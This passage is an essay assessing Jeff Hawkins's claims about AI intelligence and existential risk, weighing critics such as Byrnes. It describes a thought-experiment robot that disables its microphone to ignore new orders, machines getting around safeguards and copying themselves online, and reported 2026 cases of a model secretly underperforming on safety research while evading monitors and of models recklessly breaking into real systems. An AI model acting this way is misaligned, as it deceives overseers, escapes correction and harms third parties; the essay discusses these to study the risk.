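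How much this matters depends on the job. Hawkins wanted to be able to freeze a smart car's memory in case the car picked up bad habits. He thought a machine for discovering mathematical proofs would need to keep learning from experience, and AI has since done very well at that job.

The argument from energy is weaker. Ahmad compares the brain's 20 watts with ChatGPT, which in January 2023 used about as much electricity as 175,000 people, and calls the growth in AI's computing needs "completely unsustainable". But ChatGPT had about 100 million users by then, so each user accounted for about 0.2% of one person's electricity use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person would have taken an hour to write the answer, Gemini used less energy. This comparison leaves out the energy for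 training, and agents use far more energy on long tasks than a single prompt does. High energy use is a drawback, but it doesn't show that a system can't be intelligent.

Ahmad's company also sells ways to reduce that cost. Hawkins may never have made the stronger argument that language models use too much energy to reach general intelligence. In the Thousand Brains forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, someone looked for such a remark, and the closest match was a comment about making the models cheaper to run.

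### How much credit Hawkins deserves

*On Intelligence* put prediction at the center of intelligence years before most people had heard of language models, which first learn by predicting the next piece of text. That was a good call, but the idea wasn't new. Hawkins more or less admits this in the prologue, where he says that many of the book's ideas had existed before. Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference in the 1860s. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), published a year before the book, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word.

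Hawkins's influence on Andrew Ng may matter more. Ng, who helped start Google's deep-learning team, called Hawkins an "inspiration to countless AI researchers" in *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014). According to the LessWrong post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, Ng credits Hawkins with publicizing the hypothesis that one learning algorithm underlies most of what the brain does, and says this pushed him as a young researcher toward areas that could lead to general AI. The hypothesis originated with Mountcastle, and the post adds that it already seems to have been widely known.

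Ng then pursued the idea using backpropagation, which sends errors backward through a network to adjust its connections. In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins had dismissed the networks that used this method because they did not account for time, had no feedback after training, and had a trivial structure compared with the brain's.

This was a fair description of many networks in the 1980s. At a conference in 1987, Hawkins encountered a company called Nestor, which was offering to license a handwriting-recognition neural network for $1 million. He went home and in two days designed a recognizer that used no neural network, which later became the basis of the PalmPilot's text entry. He concluded that neural networks were not much of an improvement on traditional methods.

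Hawkins was generalizing from very small networks. Pan, on the blog tianpan.co, argues that later designs met two of his three objections in their own way, by processing whole sequences and by stacking many layers, but that the top-down feedback he wanted is still mostly missing. There is a minor objection even to that last point, because a language model uses each word it writes as input for the next. In any case, the training method Hawkins dismissed produced every success in the table above.

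### Whether language models understand anything

Language models appear to pass a test of understanding that Hawkins offered in his 2004 book, which makes it harder for him to reply that none of this is true intelligence.

The test builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His written answers convince a Chinese speaker outside that he understands the language, but neither he nor the book does. Hawkins agreed with Searle, but added that if the room contained a memory system like the cortex's, which predicted the next characters and the next events in a story, then "we could say with confidence that the room understood Chinese".

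A language model predicts the next characters, but Hawkins can still exclude it because he requires the memory to be like the cortex's. If the memory must be designed like the cortex, only his own approach can qualify. If it only has to do what the cortex's memory does, the question is whether the network contains a model of the world.

Researchers have found a world model in a simple case. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity to match a different position, the model changed its predictions to moves that were legal in the new one. This shows that a system trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface statistics.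 But Othello is simple, and the result doesn't prove that chatbots have a good model of everyday objects such as mugs.

"Not truly intelligent" could still mean that such a machine should be unable to do certain things. In 2004 Hawkins complained that successful AI programs were good only at the one thing they were built for, which is no longer true. He also thought that a machine would need most of a human's experiences and emotions to converse like one on all matters. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine and then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character, as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat doesn't test conversation on all matters, but the result is far from what Hawkins expected.

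The remaining limits are slow learning from experience and unreliable vision. A machine with both would fall short of a capable adult in many jobs. Hawkins's claim that these limits will last "forever" is still open to disproof, but no event could confirm it.

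## Whether intelligent machines could threaten humanity

Hawkins has said for more than twenty years that intelligent machines will not threaten humanity's existence. His view combines three claims:

- Machines will have no unwanted drives unless engineers design them in.
- People will keep control of the machines.
- Nothing the machines do will cause human extinction.

In 2026 AI companies reported cases that count against the first two claims, although these cases involved language models, not the cortex-like machines Hawkins wants to build. There is much less evidence about the third claim. Besides extinction, a permanent loss of control could count as an existential risk, even if everyone survived.

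### What Hawkins has said since 2004

In *On Intelligence*, Hawkins argued that people fear intelligent machines because they confuse intelligence with human drives such as ambition and fear. Those drives come from the older parts of the brain, which he thought engineers would not copy. A machine would therefore have nothing like human emotions unless somebody took great trouble to add them. LaBlogga (2006), in *Intelligent Machines*, welcomed this view of machines as tools under human control rather than as a self-evolving AI that might dominate humanity.

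By December 2014 Hawkins had told a conference that AI is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is, according to an EE Times report that Jurvetson reposted. The next year he wrote an essay for the technology site Recode called *The Terminator Is Not Coming*. *How We Learn to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots* (2015) quotes him describing the changes ahead as "almost completely beneficial, indeed thrilling".

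*Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists a reply to Hawkins on self-replication, human-like AI, the intelligence explosion and timelines. After a 2019 interview, Byrnes complained that Hawkins seemed never to have heard the case for existential risk from anyone who could explain it properly.

*A Thousand Brains* (2021) partly answers that complaint. It contains Hawkins's fullest case, and Byrnes acknowledges that it correctly describes goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a goal that differs from what its makers or users want. Hawkins defended his position that year against the writer Sam Harris and again in August on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In 2023 he told Sima that AI "will not turn on us and destroy humanity", and named misinformation and warfare as the obvious problems.

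Hawkins had not changed his mind by 2025. On The Jim Rutt Show he said the idea of machines running away and taking over the world was nonsense, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom "went off the deep end" in the book *Superintelligence*. But he also said somebody has to give these machines their tasks and goals, and "we have to be careful of that part". This was a small shift in emphasis, since he had already told Fridman that AI, like all technology, is dangerous in the wrong hands.

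### A map needs somewhere to go

Hawkins's main argument is that the neocortex learns a model of the world, which he compares to a map. Traders and raiders can both use a map, but "a map has no motivations on its own". On this argument, a machine that copies only the cortex would have a great deal of knowledge but no motivations.

Byrnes is an unusually useful critic of Hawkins. Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's theory of the brain and agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but still thinks a cortex-like machine could cause human extinction.

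A map doesn't act, which is a difficulty for Hawkins's argument because he wants machines that do. He wants to send robots to Mars to build a habitat for people, and he told Rutt that they would have to run experiments, improvise tools and solve problems without help from Earth. Hawkins says in the book that such robots need goals, since nobody would want the construction crew to spend the day lying in the sun.

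He explains how brains get goals with an imagined conversation in which the cortex proposes plans and an older part of the brain judges them. The old brain is hungry and asks for food. The cortex calmly reports two places to find some, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the tigers with alarm, and the cortex drops the plan to cross the field.

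Byrnes asks what engineers should use as the judge. If it's intelligent enough to understand the world, it needs goals of its own and the engineers are back where they started. If it's a simple program, it can't understand most of what it is judging. Suppose the robots on Mars need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and they have run out. The judge has no idea what a lubricant is. It has to work backward from the goal, learning first that plans involving oxygen machines are good, then gears, then lubricants. Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong:

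- **The engineers specify the wrong goal.** A machine that runs a company to maximize its share price might make good decisions for a year or two, until it is clever enough to hack the stock exchange.
- **The learned values drift away from the goal.** Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and who is in favor of thwarting it.

The second example is a joke, but it also raises a serious objection. If Hawkins's cortex can overrule the drives evolution gave him, an artificial cortex might overrule the drives engineers gave it.

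Hawkins could reply that the judge doesn't have to be so simple. A commenter suggested to Byrnes that the judge could be a neural network, trained to recognize good and bad plans without having goals of its own. Byrnes was open to this but didn't know what examples to train it on.

A more radical option would be to leave out the judge and build only the map, which people could consult. Byrnes used to like this idea but has become less keen on it, partly because people will want robots that do things. Byrnes also suspects that a machine without rewards would not think very well, because rewards teach a mind which lines of thought are worth pursuing, when to break a problem into parts and when to give up. The history of language models supports at least the first worry. A model trained only to predict text is fairly close to Hawkins's map, and developers usually then train it with rewards because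 they want it to do useful work.

Hawkins told Fridman that Harris was relying on intuition, while Hawkins himself was talking about something he understood and was building. But the map is the part he understands best. Byrnes thinks the brain stores at least some of its learned judgments about which plans are good in the basal ganglia, which even the 2025 version of Hawkins's theory mostly doesn't cover. Hawkins's expertise is therefore weakest on the part of the machine that Byrnes is worried about.

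### Safeguards

Hawkins expects engineers to build in safeguards, and gives his car as an example. It normally follows his commands, but if he is about to hit something, it overrides them and brakes.

Byrnes also favors safeguards, but points out that a car doesn't try to get around its brakes. Suppose engineers add a module that blocks an intelligent machine from copying its source code. This would be useful early on, when the machine is still clumsy and might do something dangerous by accident. But if the machine later has a reason to copy itself, the module becomes an obstacle that is much less intelligent than the machine. Byrnes thinks the safeguard will probably last only if the machine's goals favor keeping it, in which case the machine might even repair it when it breaks. Engineers would then have to know how to install those goals.

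They could also try to make the safeguard unbreakable. Byrnes mentions a proposal to keep a machine inside several airtight boxes, with Faraday cages to block radio signals and laser interlocks on the doors. He thinks something like this might work, but it's a much bigger project than automatic braking.

### The robot that won't listen

Hawkins argues that goal misalignment depends on two improbable conditions. The machine would have to accept its first order and ignore later ones, and it would have to seize enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He asks why anyone would design a machine that accepted only its first order.

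Nobody would need to. Byrnes borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, about a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee:

1. The robot sets off, and its owner comes over to ask for tea instead.
2. The robot predicts that once it hears the new order, it will fetch tea and the coffee will never arrive.
3. It judges this outcome by the goal it has now, which is still coffee, and rejects it.
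4. It considers switching off its microphone. It would then never hear the new order, and the coffee would arrive.
5. It switches off its microphone.

Instrumental convergence, an argument usually credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, holds that machines with many different goals would have reason to preserve themselves, resist changes to their goals and gain resources, because doing so would help them achieve almost any goal. The argument implies that engineers have to prevent these motives from arising, whereas Hawkins thinks machines would not have them unless engineers built them in.

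Byrnes agrees that engineers should try the obvious remedy, a better goal such as "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise", but expects installing a goal to be gradual and error-prone. Small errors matter if most goals lead to trouble. The example also assumes a robot that can foresee changes to its own goals and plan around them. A thought experiment can show how such a robot would come to ignore orders, but not how often real machines would do so.

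### Whether a machine could seize enough

Hawkins's second condition is harder to meet. He argues that a machine would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transportation to stop people from switching it off. A machine put in charge of nuclear weapons might instead try blackmail, but societies already guard against that danger in humans, for example by requiring several people to launch a missile. He also told Fridman that humans are very good at surviving and that killing them all would be very difficult.

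He undercut this argument a few minutes later in the same interview, when he said that the real danger was self-replication and gave engineered viruses as an example. He thought many people could now cheaply make a virus capable of wiping out humanity. If a few terrorists could do this, a hostile machine wouldn't need to control most of the world's transportation either.

Hawkins was less worried about self-replicating robots. To reproduce without people, a machine would have to be a factory that builds factories, mines its own materials and finds its own energy. He did not expect anyone to build one in the next hundred years. Fridman objected that companies would be tempted to try because automated factories make money, and Hawkins answered that society would have to regulate them.

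But software doesn't need a factory to copy itself, only access to another computer. Hawkins must know this, since he mentioned computer viruses in the same conversation. In Byrnes's hypothetical scenario, the company-running machine copies itself across the internet, earns money there and hires freelancers for odd jobs that make no sense to them on their own. That would require much less than control of the world's factories.

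### Speed and the intelligence explosion

Harris was more worried about speed. The blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI* summarizes their debate on the Making Sense podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*. In its summary, Harris argued that machines will think so much faster than people that their makers won't be able to follow what is happening inside them, so there must be countless ways to stumble into danger.

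Hawkins replied that an intelligent machine would be more like a smart computer. He said people could put bad things in it, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". The blogger objected that people always say this about themselves until their norms break down. It's also an odd thing to say about computers, because people write malicious software every day. But Hawkins took the question seriously, telling Harris that he worried about it a lot and didn't want to do something stupid.

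Speed also matters to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines get good enough at AI research to build better machines, which do the research even faster, until they far surpass people. Hawkins told Fridman two things that count against this idea. First, learning takes movement. To learn a new house, for example, people have to walk through it and open the doors, and a machine that thinks a million times faster would still have to wait for a door to open. Second, a computer does not change how it computes once it is built.

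The first point applies well to biology or farming, where experiments can't be sped up. It matters less for AI research, because many of the experiments are computer programs. The second point leaves out the possibility that a machine could help design its successor without changing itself.

Something like this has begun. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It judged that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. This doubling is not an intelligence explosion, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to everything else. But it suggests that AI can speed up its own development without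 first learning about the world the way a child does.

### What AI systems did in 2026

OpenAI has reported some of the best evidence against Hawkins's claim that unwanted drives have to be designed in. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

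OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. But the model did not refuse openly, and the company's monitors mostly failed to catch it.

This result supports half of Hawkins's argument. He says that goals come from something outside the model of the world, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, when developers train an AI system with rewards. But OpenAI presumably did not intend to make a system that would secretly do worse at safety research, and it did not find which part of the training was responsible.

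Anthropic's cases are more about control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had given too little weight to signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

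Hawkins could reasonably call this human error. The models were doing the job they had been given, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and none of this looks like a desire to dominate anyone. But goal misalignment doesn't require such a desire. Hawkins mentions in the book that people call it the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, after the story of a servant that keeps carrying out an order long after its master wants it to stop. The Claude models also kept going when they had reason to stop. An ordinary mistake had already defeated the safeguard, so it didn't take a brilliant machine to do it.

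People kept control overall, since the companies found these problems, studied them and published the results. But OpenAI's monitors missed most of the cases at that company, and a claim that people will keep control has to hold for missed cases too.

Hawkins's best defense is that these systems are language models, which he has never regarded as intelligent in his sense. A machine modeled on the cortex might behave differently, but Monty can't yet show whether it would, because its only goal so far is to recognize objects. Hawkins's first claim is therefore still open for cortex-like machines, but wrong as a rule about AI in general. He also can't exclude language models completely, because the interview in which he assured Sima that AI would not turn on humanity was largely about ChatGPT.

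### Why survival so far is weak evidence

No AI system has caused a catastrophe close to the scale of human extinction. This is weak evidence about the risk from more capable systems, because most people who worry about extinction would not have expected it by now. They worry about machines that can outwit their human supervisors in most of what those supervisors do.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that highly capable machines would cause a catastrophe. They also think that, if so, the weaker machines built so far would have had a 5% chance of causing one already. After seeing no catastrophe, they should lower their estimate to

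(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.19

or 19%. If they had thought the weaker machines had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, they should go down to 11%. So the years of safety count for much more against someone who expected disaster from today's systems than against someone like Byrnes, who is worried about machines that nobody has built.

Smaller failures are more informative because they can show whether a problem exists before it becomes disastrous. But they don't show that the problem will lead to human extinction. A model that does poor work on a coding task is a long way from one that can defeat every human attempt to stop it, and engineers may find better ways to specify goals before anyone builds such a powerful model. Hawkins's claim that extinction will not follow is still unresolved.

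Hawkins does worry about extinction from other causes. He told Fridman that humans might destroy themselves, and that intelligent machines would, on balance, help people understand such risks and deal with problems like climate change. That is a real benefit and a reason against delaying these machines.

In the longer run, he hopes machines will carry human knowledge away from Earth and preserve it if humanity dies out. An episode of The Trajectory, a podcast about what might come after humanity, is titled *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*. Such machines would have to look after themselves for a very long time, and if they left with the wrong goals, there might be nobody to correct them.
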